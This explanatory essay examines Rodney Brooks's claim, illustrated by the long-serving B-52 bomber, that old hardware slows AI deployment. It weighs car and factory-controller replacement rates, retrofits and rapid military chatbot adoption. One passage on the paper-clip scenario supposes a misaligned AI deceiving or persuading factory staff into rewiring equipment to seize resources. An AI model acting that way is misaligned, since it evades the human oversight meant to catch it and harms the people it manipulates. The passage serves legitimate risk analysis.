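# Rodney Brooks's B-52 example and the speed of AI deployment

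## What Brooks argued and how the B-52 fits in

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how long it will take to pass from the laboratory into everyday use. In 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that AI that has to work through machines will spread slowly even once the software works, because owners keep expensive machines for decades. His example was the B-52, a bomber that the US Air Force first flew in the 1950s and still flies.

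Brooks joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984 and directed its AI Lab, and then its larger computer science and AI laboratory, until 2007 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He has also started several robot companies, including iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Rethink Robotics.

Deployment, adoption and diffusion are easy to confuse in this debate. Deployment means putting a working technology into regular use outside the laboratory. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to start using it, and surveys usually measure adoption as the share of people or organisations that use the technology. Diffusion is the technology's spread through a population or economy over time. A firm that puts its first delivery robots on the street has deployed them, and a supermarket that orders ten has adopted them, but diffusion may have barely begun.

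### The essay and its two versions

Brooks (2017) set out the argument at length in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, posted on his blog on 7 September. *MIT Technology Review* published a second version on 6 October, which Brooks (2025) described as "more tightly edited". Both versions begin with a news story claiming that robots would take half of existing jobs within 10 to 20 years. The story appeared to predict that the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States would fall from one million to 50,000. Brooks asked how many robots were doing that work in 2017 and answered that there were none.

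Brooks traced such forecasts to seven errors. The first six are overrating a technology in the short run and underrating it in the long run; treating imagined technology as magic without limits; inferring broad competence from one good performance; reading human meanings into words such as "learn"; assuming that exponential growth will continue; and imagining that one invention arrives while nothing else changes. He uses the B-52 as an example of the seventh, "speed of deployment".

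### The argument from hardware

Brooks (2017) starts with web software. Platforms such as Facebook release new features almost hourly, and engineers can easily withdraw any that fail. Companies take more care with code that earns money, such as code that places advertisements, but even there changes go out within weeks. This pace is possible because software has a low marginal cost, meaning that each additional copy costs little to supply.

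Hardware has a substantial marginal cost. Brooks expected many of the conventional cars on sale in 2017 to still be on the road in 2040, and he mentions that he lives in a building from 1904. Economists call the machines, vehicles and buildings in use at a given time the capital stock, and the number of years a piece of equipment stays in use its service life. When service lives are long, owners replace only a small part of the stock each year, and a technology built into new equipment can enter the stock no faster than owners replace the old equipment.

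Brooks writes that capital costs keep hardware in use even when parts of it are high-tech and "even when it has an existential mission to play". His two examples of hardware with such a mission, the B-52H and the Minuteman III, both carry nuclear weapons. The B-52H is the last model of the bomber. The Minuteman III is a land-based missile that the United States introduced in 1970, and its launch system relied on eight-inch floppy disks in 2017. Brooks also writes that he regularly saw decades-old control equipment and PCs in factories.

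Brooks then turns to AI. He thinks many researchers and commentators imagine that the world is already digital, so that a new AI system will quickly change what happens on the factory floor or in the supply chain. He considers this plainly false, and says that deploying self-driving cars, his main example, takes "decades, not years".

Brooks does not number his steps, but the argument can take this form:

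1. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing, so new software can reach its users within hours or weeks.
2. Another unit of hardware costs a significant amount to make and install.
3. Because of that cost, owners keep hardware in use for decades, even when it is technically advanced and its task is vital. **(The B-52 supports this premise.)**
4. Hardware already in use is slow and expensive to reconfigure, so owners cannot simply add new AI to it.
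5. Much of what people expect AI to change, such as driving and manufacturing, it can change only by working through hardware.
6. Therefore AI of this kind will spread over decades.

The B-52 is good evidence for the third premise, because the Air Force has a very large budget and strong reasons to want the best equipment. It doesn't support the fourth premise, for which Brooks relies on factories. If anything, the Air Force's current programme to give the old bombers new engines and radar counts against that premise. The fifth premise is about AI, so an aircraft from 1961 has no bearing on it.

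Brooks attributes the B-52's long life to capital costs, but the Air Force gives a different reason, according to *The B-52* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. The Air Force has two newer bombers, the B-1 and the B-2, and is developing a third, the B-21. It keeps the B-52 because the aircraft complements them. The B-52 can fly 8,800 miles without refuelling, carry 70,000 pounds, and deliver nuclear weapons, which few other aircraft can do. Both reasons may well apply. The difference matters for AI, since an owner who keeps an old machine because it is good enough might replace it early if AI made the new one much better, while an owner who cannot afford the new one would have to wait regardless.

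Readers of the blog soon questioned Brooks's third premise. One had looked through advertisements for used cars and found that the great majority were less than ten years old, which made "many" cars surviving to 2040 seem doubtful. Brooks replied that a shorter service life would make little difference. Manufacturers would probably keep selling cars into the 2030s that could never drive themselves, and even if each lasted only ten years, human drivers might be on the road until about 2045. His answer adds a second delay, because the stock of old cars starts to shrink only once manufacturers stop adding to it. Another reader objected that cars had replaced horse-drawn carriages in less than two decades. Brooks answered the reader's larger point, about preparing for risks from AI, but did not address the carriages. They are a fair kind of counterexample, since carriages are hardware too.

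Facebook's hourly releases go to people who already use Facebook, so they show that a company can deploy a new version quickly, not that people or firms adopt a new product quickly. Brooks's later writing puts more weight on slow adoption. In January 2018 he summed up the seventh error, without mentioning hardware, as a tendency to underestimate how long adoption takes after a first demonstration. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he writes that software copies still cost nothing, yet software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, because some firms wait to see how others fare and some do not want to change how they work. His example is Linux, a free operating system that dates from 1991 and that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. He adds that systems based on hardware take even longer, and that a technology needs more than 50 years of use at scale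 before it reshapes the world economy.

This claim is broader than the 2017 one, and the B-52 illustrates less of it. If organisations are slow to take up even free software, old equipment adds a further delay, and the B-52 is an example only of that further delay. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request), Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. The historical cases he had picked supported him, but he offered no figures on how fast people were taking up generative AI.

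### The bomber's dates

Boeing built 744 B-52s, including 102 H models. Barksdale Air Force Base dates the first delivery of an H to May 1961, which agrees with Brooks. He dates the last one to 1963, which is a year too late. According to Minot Air Force Base's *62 Year Since the First B-52 Flight*, the last B-52H left the factory in Wichita in June 1962 and entered service that October. Landis (2025), in *FLASHBACK*, a piece for the Air Force Materiel Command's history office, also puts the final delivery in October 1962. The error doesn't weaken Brooks's argument, since the youngest of the bombers is slightly older than he thought.

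The retirement date has moved much more. The first B-52s entered service in 1955 with a projected life of 20 years, according to GAO's *B-52 Bomber* (2026). By 2017 the Air Force expected to fly the H until at least 2040, and Brooks mentioned talk of extending its life to 100 years. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes B-52 modernization milestones*, now reports that the upgrades should keep the aircraft viable through 2050. GAO gives "through 2050" in one place and "through the 2050s" in another, and the second would mean retirement in about 2060. Defense News' *The new B-52* (2024) refers to century-old bombers, an age that the first B-52H would reach in 2061 and the last in 2062.

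| End of service | Basis | Years since first B-52H delivery (1961) | Years since last B-52H delivery (1962) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Brooks, as a minimum | 79 | 78 |
| 2050 | GAO and Stassis | 89 | 88 |
| About 2060 | GAO's "through the 2050s" | about 99 | about 98 |

A service life of "about 90 years" assumes that the B-52 stays in service until 2050, which is 89 years after 1961 and 88 years after 1962. The figure does not appear in Brooks's blog essay, where the firm date of 2040 gives just under 80 years. It is also partly a forecast, because the oldest B-52H had served for 65 years by late 2026. Reaching 2050 depends on a modernisation programme in which GAO found cost, schedule or performance problems in ten of 13 projects.

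Only some B-52s of the final model have lasted this long. GAO counts 76 still in the inventory, about one in ten of all those built, and the earlier models are gone. Even the remaining aircraft are often unfit to fly a mission. Defense News reports that the share able to do so fell from 78% in 2012 to 59% in 2022, at a time when key parts were becoming hard to find because their makers had closed or moved to other business. Still, 65 years is more than three times the life the Air Force first projected, which is enough to support the third premise.

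### The forecasts Brooks was answering

Jobs were only one of his targets. The blog essay sorts predictions about AI into four groups, which Brooks labels A to D:

- **A** is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means autonomous agents that operate in the world much as living beings do.
- **B** is the singularity, the idea that AI will become better than people at AI research and then improve itself so fast that nobody can foresee what follows.
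- **C** is misaligned AI: machines that are extremely good at carrying out tasks and do not share human values.
- **D** is malevolent AI, which comes to dislike people and decides to destroy them.

Brooks labels each of the seven errors with the letters of the predictions it distorts most, and the seventh has B, C and D. He does not explain why A is missing, but it is probably because slow deployment limits what a machine can do in the world and has little to do with whether researchers can build it. The magazine version, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, has no letters. It opens with mass job losses, the singularity, and AI "that has values different from ours and might try to destroy us", the last of which combines C and D.

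Brooks applies the hardware argument most directly to a thought experiment about misaligned AI, in which a machine given the sole goal of making as many paper clips as possible starts turning all the matter it can reach into paper clips. He replies to it twice in the essay. He first argues that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society yet fail to understand the trouble it was causing. Later, under the seventh error, he argues that the machine would have to redirect factories to seize resources. Changing the flow of control in most factories takes weeks of study by consultants, and then teams of tradespeople have to rewire the equipment. He therefore calls the scenario "a nutty fantasy" and expects people to be "in the loop worrying about physical wiring for decades to come". He told one reader that AI researchers who imagine a smart system commandeering a factory don't know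 that this layer of old controllers exists. The magazine version of the seventh error seems to omit the paper clips. In the text that Decision Management Community quotes, Brooks goes straight from the mistaken belief in a digital world to the slow spread of robotics and AI.

Brooks needs the hardware reply to prove much more here than it does against the forecast about gardeners. If most owners replace their equipment slowly, robots will not take over nearly all groundskeeping in 20 years, even if a few owners move quickly. But the paper clip machine is assumed to be cleverer than the people who run the factories, so it might persuade or deceive them into doing the rewiring for it. People in the loop are a safeguard only if they notice what is going on and refuse. Against such a machine, Brooks needs his first reply, that real intelligence would bring understanding with it, which does not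 depend on the age of the equipment. The singularity raises a similar difficulty. He defines it as beginning with AI doing AI research, and much of that work consists of writing and running programs. By his first premise, a new version of a program costs almost nothing to send out.

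## The case that long-lived equipment slows AI

The hardware argument is strongest when it concerns millions of ordinary owners, such as drivers and factory managers, rather than one superhumanly intelligent machine. Each owner replaces equipment when it suits them, which limits how fast the whole stock can change.

### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose owners replace a share *r* of a stock of equipment each year (the replacement rate), and a share *f* of what they buy has the new technology. The new technology's share of the stock then grows each year by:

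*r* × *f*

If owners replace 10% of their equipment each year and half of the new units have the technology, the share of equipment with it grows by five percentage points a year. The formula holds until the first of those units wear out, because some purchases then only replace equipment that already had the technology. It also assumes that owners get the technology only by buying new equipment, not by retrofitting what they have with new parts or software.

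US cars are a good example. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) counted 289 million cars and light trucks in use, up three million in a year. Mobility Global's *U.S. VEHICLE SALES UNLIKELY TO REGAIN PRE-PANDEMIC LEVELS THIS DECADE* (2026) forecasts sales of 16.1 million in 2026. If the fleet has grown by another three million since the S&P count, those sales would equal about 5.5% of it.

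If every new car sold from tomorrow could drive itself, the self-driving share of the fleet would rise by 5.5 points a year and reach half after about nine years. A gradual start is more realistic. If the self-driving share of sales rises evenly from zero to 100% over ten years, it averages half over that decade, and the self-driving share of the fleet reaches 27.5%. The other 22.5 points take about four more years, so the fleet reaches the halfway point after about 14 years. An even rise in sales delays the halfway point by half the length of the rise, so a 16-year rise would put it about 17 years away.

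Even these figures slightly overstate the pace of turnover. S&P Global Mobility found that owners scrap 4.5% of the fleet each year, or about 13 million vehicles, so about three million of the new ones enlarge the fleet rather than replace old vehicles. Allowing for that growth raises the nine-year figure to about ten years.

Americans are also keeping their cars for longer. The average vehicle on US roads was a record 13 years old in early 2026, up from 10.4 in 2008, according to Herald Economy's *새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026), a Korean newspaper report that draws on the Japanese daily Nikkei. It attributes the rise to expensive new cars, high interest on car loans and better durability. Kirchner (2026), in *Why Toyota Sees America's New Car Crisis As An Opportunity*, reports that a Toyota executive also gave the 13-year figure in December and said that for many households the question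 is whether they can afford to replace their car. This concern about affordability fits Brooks's explanation, capital cost, better than it fits the Air Force's reasons for keeping the B-52.

The same numbers help settle the dispute between Brooks and the reader who looked through used-car advertisements. If a fleet stays the same size, dividing that size by annual sales gives the average service life, here about 18 years. Most cars from 2017 will probably be gone by 2040, when they would be 23 years old, but "many" survivors is a reasonable guess. Advertisements are a poor guide to the age of the cars people keep.

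Electric cars illustrate the formula because they too can enter the fleet only as new vehicles. Anderson (2026) reports in *The Average Chinese Car Is Under 7 Years Old* that about half of the 34.2 million new cars registered in China in 2025 were battery-powered, plug-in hybrid or fuel-cell models, but such cars made up only 12% of those in use. His figures imply a fleet of about 366 million and an annual replacement rate of about 9.3%, so at that level of sales the electric share of the fleet could rise by almost five points a year. The same share of sales would add less than three points a year in the US. Brooks puts the actual electric share of US sales in 2025 below 8.5%, which adds less than half a point a year.

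Driver-assistance features are closer to AI. Automatic emergency braking, for example, uses sensors to detect an obstacle and brakes without the driver. A new safety feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). The institute, which analyses insurance claims, has projected that 95% of registered US vehicles will have rear cameras in 2039 and automatic emergency braking in 2045, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet reports.

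The cameras are the more useful example, because US rules have required them in all new cars since 2018. Even so, the fleet is projected to take 21 years to reach 95%, compared with 17 under the simple formula. The formula underestimates the time needed for the last stretch, when some new cars have already crashed or worn out and some very old ones are still running. The institute adds that government mandates and safety ratings can speed up adoption. They mainly raise *f*, and have much less effect on how soon people get rid of the cars they own.

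### Factory controllers

Factories replace equipment slowly, and the new technology makes up only a small share of what they buy. The equipment Brooks has in mind is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that switches machinery on and off in sequence. Many times a second, a PLC reads inputs such as buttons and sensors, runs its program, and sets outputs such as motors and valves.

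Before PLCs arrived in 1968, factories did this with relays. A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet. Current in a coil closes a contact, which lets current into another circuit. An engineer could wire relays together so that a motor would start only if the safety guard was shut and the operator had pressed a button. Changing that rule meant rewiring the relays.

The PLC moved the rule into a program but kept the form of the old circuits. Brooks writes that engineers still program PLCs as though they were networks of 24-volt relays, with the "coil" as the basic unit. Keeping the old form had a commercial purpose at first. According to Packaging World's *The PLC Will Not Die*, plant managers in 1968 did not want computers, so salesmen avoided the word. The familiar notation also let electricians who understood relay diagrams work on the new machines.

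The cables on a production line also imitate older equipment. In many plants Ethernet cables have replaced some of the old wires, but Brooks explains that each cable connects one device to another instead of forming part of an open network. The signals on it imitate an older serial link that itself imitated 24-volt switching. Part of the line's logic is therefore in the layout of the cables, so even if an AI system had found a better way to run the line, changing it would still take the weeks of study and rewiring that Brooks described in his reply to the paper clip scenario.

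Brooks had also seen factory PCs running Windows 3.0, which Microsoft released in 1990. The PCs had done the same job reliably for more than two decades, and their owners saw no reason to change them. One large maker of control equipment told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. In these cases, even the software changes as slowly as the hardware, although another copy costs almost nothing.

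Much of this equipment was new, however. Brooks found PLCs in new factories in the United States, Europe and Asia, and on the day he wrote, Tesla was advertising for PLC technicians at its plant in Fremont, California. Those buyers were free to choose something else, so long service lives can't explain why a new factory installs a design from 1968, though they can explain why a 1990 PC is still running.

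More recent interviews suggest why manufacturers hesitate to let AI run their machines. For Packaging World, Nikki Gonzales asked plant engineers, machine builders and control suppliers about controllers with AI built in. An engineering leader at Procter & Gamble told her he would not put one on a production line. Rebooting a desktop computer takes a minute, he said, but stopping a line means lost production. His counterpart at Cargill was interested, but all of that company's AI work was meant to help people make decisions, not run machines. Others worried that a supplier would end up owning the data and whatever the AI learned from it, and nobody had yet shown them a clear financial return.

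Safety certification is a harder obstacle. An emergency stop has to work the same way every time, so plants use deterministic hardware, which always responds to the same inputs with the same outputs within a fixed time. Vention markets an AI controller as the start of a "post-PLC era", but told Gonzales that this description did not yet apply to certified machine safety. Vention began full commercial shipping of the controller only in late 2025, and confidentiality agreements prevented it from naming a customer using it.

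Gonzales recommends putting AI in the operator's screen and leaving the PLC alone. She works for Weintek USA, which sells operator screens, so her conclusion deserves some caution. There is less reason to doubt what manufacturers told her, since they would have to buy the new controllers. She reports that they want equipment that will make money for 20, 30 or 50 years and still be supported at the end of that time. Journalists and vendors have been declaring the PLC obsolete since at least 1998, and each time PLC makers absorbed the useful part of the rival technology. The same may be happening with AI, which the big suppliers now offer mainly as a tool for writing controller code and helping operators.

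Old controllers cause problems for the plants that keep them. In Control Design's *Why you should upgrade your control system every 10 years*, Tobey Strauch, who manages control upgrades at the metals company Arconic, describes plants running 40-year-old systems. These systems lack basic security, their circuit cards can fail when someone turns the power off and on, and only one or two older employees understand them. Managers still put off replacement because they have to justify it again in every annual budget, and design and bidding then take about a year. Strauch recommends upgrading every ten years but expects this to mean every twenty in practice.

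Her figures let readers compare controllers with cars. If plants spread their purchases evenly, they replace 5% of their controllers a year on a 20-year cycle and 2.5% on a 40-year cycle.

| Stock | Replaced each year | Years to reach half if every purchase qualifies at once | Years to reach half if the share of purchases climbs to 100% over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in China | 9.3% | 5 | 10 |
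| US cars | 5.5% | 9 | 14 |
| Factory controllers, 20-year cycle | 5% | 10 | 15 |
| Factory controllers, 40-year cycle | 2.5% | 20 | 25 |

The last column is too high for controllers, because almost none of those being bought have AI in the controller itself, and several buyers do not want that share to rise. But Strauch warns that new PLCs will not last 40 years. If she is right, factories will replace them more often, whether or not anyone wants AI.

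### From metal to business habits

When owners could buy the new technology and choose not to, the cause of the delay is no longer the equipment. Brooks's later writing moves in this direction. In his essay on four time scales, posted on 1 August 2026, he argues that people make bad forecasts by confusing four processes that run at very different speeds:

1. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Brooks counts about sixty years of research behind today's large language models, the systems that run chatbots.
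2. Hype can take months. Brooks saw no advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco buses in mid-2025, and a year later he could hardly find a bus with AI advertisements for anything else.
3. Deployment at scale usually takes at least 20 years, even for software.
4. Reshaping the world economy takes more than 50 years.

An example of the first comes from Brooks's own career. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he describes an idea he contributed 40 years ago to a field now central to drones and mobile robots, and says it took 30 years to start becoming practical.

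His explanation has changed by the third time scale, where software has its own delay, caused by firms' caution and habits. His example, Linux, is a free version of Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Commercial versions of Unix were on sale about 15 years later, by which time, Brooks writes, Microsoft Windows was dominant. Every graduate student in computer science had heard of Linux within five years of its start, long before Microsoft adopted it.

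Microsoft is an odd choice of end point, since it sold the main rival to Linux and had more reason than almost anyone to resist it. Google, founded in 1998, ran its servers on Linux from the start. Still, the contrast arguably supports Brooks's argument. Google could adopt free software at once because it had no existing system to replace and no established way of working to defend, while older firms took much longer.

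The fourth time scale has less support. Brooks lists domesticated animals, sailing ships, domestic electrification, air travel and container shipping, but he gives no dates and doesn't define what counts as reshaping an economy. Without a definition, it is hard to tell whether a technology took 30 years or 60 to do so.

Attributing the delay to habits rather than equipment makes the argument broader but less exact. It now covers AI that needs no new machines, such as a chatbot in an accounts department. Sales and fleet figures put a rough limit on how fast self-driving cars can replace the cars people own, but habits have no service life, so nothing comparable sets a minimum time for an accounts department to change how it works. The change might take twenty years, or one year if a competitor has halved its costs. Brooks therefore has to rely on history to estimate the delay.

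### Electrification and "normal technology"

The best-known historical case is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). David wanted to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much, and he found a similar delay a century earlier. Companies opened central power stations in London and New York in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. They took roughly two more decades to supply half.

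David's explanation has two parts, and the first is the same as Brooks's 2017 argument. Manufacturers had working plants built for steam and water power, and scrapping them early was not profitable. Electric motors spread sooner in fast-growing industries, which were building new plants anyway.

The second part is about organisation. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with electric motors but kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel but ran the factory much as before. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and one machine could stop without stopping the rest. Architects, engineers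 and managers needed years to learn how to do this. Productivity growth in US manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, and David credits electrification with about half of the acceleration.

Electrification is stronger evidence for a long delay than the B-52, because it covers a whole economy and a technology owners had good reason to want. It also shows how the two causes can work together. A manufacturer with an old multi-storey mill could not easily rearrange the work without a new building, and a new building was of limited use until somebody knew how to lay it out. AI that runs on existing computers doesn't require firms to replace their equipment first. They may still have to learn how to reorganize their work, if they add AI to their old procedures as early adopters attached electric motors to old shafts.

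Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply this reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), with electrification as one of their main examples. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which were transformative but spread under human control. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption and diffusion. They argue that diffusion can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions can adapt, so the economic effects of AI will probably take decades. They expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because regulators and users there want evidence before they rely on a new system. The plant engineers who would not trust AI with an emergency stop fit this pattern.

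Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would apply even if equipment were new and models improved very quickly, because hospitals would still have to test the models, retrain staff and settle who is liable for errors. They also distinguish whether people use a technology from how much of their work they do with it. They cite a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but estimate that this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but the distinction matters for later ones too, because a firm that uses AI to draft a few emails counts as an adopter just as a firm that has reorganised itself around AI does.

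The argument is weakest in assuming that AI will follow the pattern of past technologies. The factories David studied needed decades partly because only people could redesign them. Whether AI will do much of that work itself depends on what AI can do, which can't be inferred from the history of electric motors.

### Adoption lags across countries

A single case such as electrification may be unusual. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Brooks would expect that kind of delay, and the average includes technologies whose value was obvious.

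They also found that countries had adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. This counts against Brooks's "this time is different" reply, because on this measure technology cycles were getting shorter long before generative AI.

However, Comin and Hobijn's lag covers only the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, not the time it then takes to become common there. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that the lags of rich and poor countries had converged over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively they used each technology had widened. A technology can therefore reach a country sooner and still take a long time to be used heavily there.

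## The case that old equipment does not hold AI back

Long-lived equipment slows AI deployment only where a new AI system has to replace an old machine or work through it. Often it doesn't have to do either, and some of the best evidence for this comes from the B-52 itself.

### Staying in use and arriving slowly

The B-52 has stayed in service for a very long time, but it was not slow to enter service. Boeing won the contract in June 1946, flew the first prototype in April 1952 and delivered the first operational bomber in June 1955, according to *B-52 Stratofortress Modernization* (Landis, 2025). It delivered the last one only seven years later, having built 744 in all, including two prototypes. The B-52 replaced the B-36 almost one for one, according to Landis's *B-52 Stratofortress*. The Air Force retired its last B-36 in 1959, eleven years after the first had entered service. A machine's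 service life is therefore a poor guide to how soon something newer will start working beside it.

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that histories of technology concentrate on inventions and neglect what people actually use, which at any time is a mixture of old and new. One of his examples is the German army that invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with tanks, aircraft and some 600,000 horses. Using horses did not prevent the army from using tanks. But most German divisions relied on horses because the army did not have enough trucks, which is a sign that the new technology still had far to spread.

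The B-52H is also unusual, even among B-52s. Landis gives these dates for the later models:

| Model | First flight | Last one retired | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-52E | 1957 | by 1970 | at most 13 |
| B-52F | 1958 | 1978 | 20 |
| B-52D | 1956 | 1983 | 27 |
| B-52G | 1958 | 1994 | 36 |
| B-52H | 1961 | still flying | 65 so far |

Brooks picked the bomber model that lasted. Someone who picked the B-58 Hustler, a far more advanced supersonic bomber that served only from 1960 to 1970, could conclude that the Air Force scraps its bombers after a decade. Even the first operational B-52 went to a museum in 1965, ten years after delivery. *US Air Force awards Boeing $2B contract to begin B-52 engine upgrades* (Losey, 2026) reports that the Air Force plans to retire the much younger B-1 and B-2 during the 2030s because they are becoming harder and more expensive to maintain.

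Brooks can reply that cars and factory controllers do last a long time, whatever is true of bombers. He also worded his claim carefully in 2017, writing that old cars put "an inherent limit on how soon all our cars will be self driving". That limit applies to replacing every car. Human drivers will remain on the roads until the old cars are gone, but taxi drivers could lose work much earlier. A company can add self-driving taxis to streets full of old cars, and because each taxi can work most of the day, a small share of the fleet could carry a large share of paying passengers.

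A new technology can also be slow to arrive for reasons unrelated to old equipment. Brooks recalls that in 1987 a team led by Ernst Dickmanns in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public motorway, at 90 kilometres an hour. Thirty years later, Brooks could still see no path to deploying self-driving cars on a large scale. The cars already on the road cannot explain the delay, since nobody had a finished self-driving car to sell. This part of Brooks's argument rests on how hard the technology is to perfect, so it would hold even if every car wore out in five years.

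### New parts in old machines

Owners can also put new technology into the machines they have. Retrofitting adds a term to the formula for replacement. If owners upgrade a share *u* of their existing stock each year, the new technology's share grows by:

*r* × *f* + *u*

Nobody has built a B-52 since 1962, so *r* is zero for that fleet and everything new comes through *u*. The H model gained satellite communications in 1979, GPS in the mid-1980s, and new mission computers and displays from 2011. According to GAO, each bomber goes to a repair depot about every four years, so an upgrade fitted there could in principle reach the whole fleet in about four years.

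The current upgrades are the most extensive in the B-52's history. GAO puts the cost of the 13 programmes at nearly $21 billion, or about $276 million for each of the 76 bombers. Losey puts the whole overhaul at $48.6 billion, which presumably includes more than the development and procurement costs that GAO counts. The largest programme replaces the engines. Each bomber has eight Pratt & Whitney engines of a type it has used since the 1960s, and the Air Force expects to be unable to support them after 2030, as Cenciotti (2026) reports in *First B-52 arrives at Boeing San Antonio for CERP modification*. Eight Rolls-Royce engines derived from a commercial model will replace them. The Air Force kept the number at eight because fewer, larger engines would have required more changes to the aircraft.

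A second programme installs a modern radar, which should be more reliable and help crews navigate, find targets and avoid bad weather. If the Air Force can make these upgrades to a bomber from 1961, a factory owner should be able to add a camera and a computer to an old production line.

Brooks's best reply is that the retrofit is slow. Putting new engines on the B-52 will take longer than it took to design the bomber and build all 744. The Air Force launched the engine programme in 2018. On 23 December 2025 it announced a contract worth more than $2 billion for Boeing to modify and test two aircraft, and the first reached Boeing's workshop in San Antonio on 30 November 2026. GAO expects flight tests to begin in late 2028 and the first re-engined bombers to be ready for operations in 2033, almost five years later than planned. Rolls-Royce's contract for 608 engines, exactly enough for 76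 aircraft, runs until September 2038.

The reasons for the delays matter more for AI than the dates. In 2023, wind tunnel tests showed that air was flowing unevenly into the new engines, which could make their fans stall in flight, and Boeing needed until June 2025 to verify a new inlet. The radar's estimated cost has risen by more than 30%, even though some fighters already use it and only about a third of the equipment is specific to the B-52. Officials blamed design changes, the contractor's performance and a more complex installation than expected, and they dropped five of the 25 original performance requirements. An AI system can be just as mature and still be hard to fit to a machine not designed for it.

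Upgrades also interfere with each other. Technicians have to remove a radio as part of another programme to make room for the radar. GAO reports that the Air Force may have to maintain as many as 31 different configurations of the B-52 between 2024 and 2036, which slows maintenance. Defense One (2026) reports that the only bomber with the finished radar crashed on 15 June 2026 and that the Air Force paused test flights.

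The missile force's floppy disks are a better example for Brooks's critics. They were part of a messaging system for the nuclear forces that ran on an IBM computer from the 1970s. In June 2019, less than two years after Brooks's essay, the Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage but kept the computer, as the trade publication C4ISRNET reported that October. The job was small because the new storage only had to do what the disks had done, whereas AI usually has to change what a machine does.

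Even a successful retrofit doesn't guarantee use. Landis dates GPS on the B-52 to the mid-1980s, but Brooks writes that the US military did not generally accept its usefulness until the early 2000s. If both are right, B-52s carried GPS for well over a decade before then.

### AI on computers people already have

Much AI can be used without installing new machines where people work. One of Brooks's readers made this point in 2017, writing that groundskeepers had nothing to worry about but that radiologists, dermatologists and lawyers who read through millions of pages of documents certainly did. The armed forces are a good test of this idea because they own some of the oldest equipment in regular use and employ many people at desks.

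In December 2025, the month of the B-52 engine contract, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. It grew from 80,000 users at launch to 1.5 million in six months (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*) and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). By late September, more than two million people had used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About three million military and civilian staff have access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*), so roughly two-thirds of them were using it within ten months, before the first bomber had reached the workshop for its new engines.

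These counts may not all measure the same thing. Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily" users, while Kelley's figure could include anyone who had ever logged in. None of them measures depth of use. But even when read most cautiously, the counts are hard to reconcile with Brooks's later claim that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up.

The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir supplies, is closer to combat. It combines data from many sources and helps military staff choose targets and weapons. During the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says this is ten times what was possible before Maven. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within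 range, so the increase isn't due to software alone. By the end of the 38-day air campaign, US forces had struck 13,000 targets, about 340 a day. Breaking Defense reports that Pentagon users were using 20 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes.

B-52s flew in the same war. CENTCOM's *B-52H Stratofortress Bombers Support Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a video from the US command for the Middle East, shows them taxiing for take-off on 2 March, and a photograph in Stassis's *B-52 modernization faces delays, cost increases, watchdog says* (2026) shows one taking off on 22 March. They attacked missile sites and command posts, according to Army Recognition's *US B-52 Bomber Strikes Iran Ballistic Missile Sites and Command Posts*. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven supported strikes across the whole battle space, so AI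 probably helped to plan some of the B-52s' missions. If so, the crews needed only a target, and the bombers needed no AI on board.

Fast uptake does not prove good results. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. He adds that officials told the *New York Times* that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The building had once been part of a military complex, according to Al-Monitor (2026), a news site that covers the Middle East. The investigation's reported finding doesn't settle whether Maven helped to select the school. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven was performing in the war, according to Al-Monitor.

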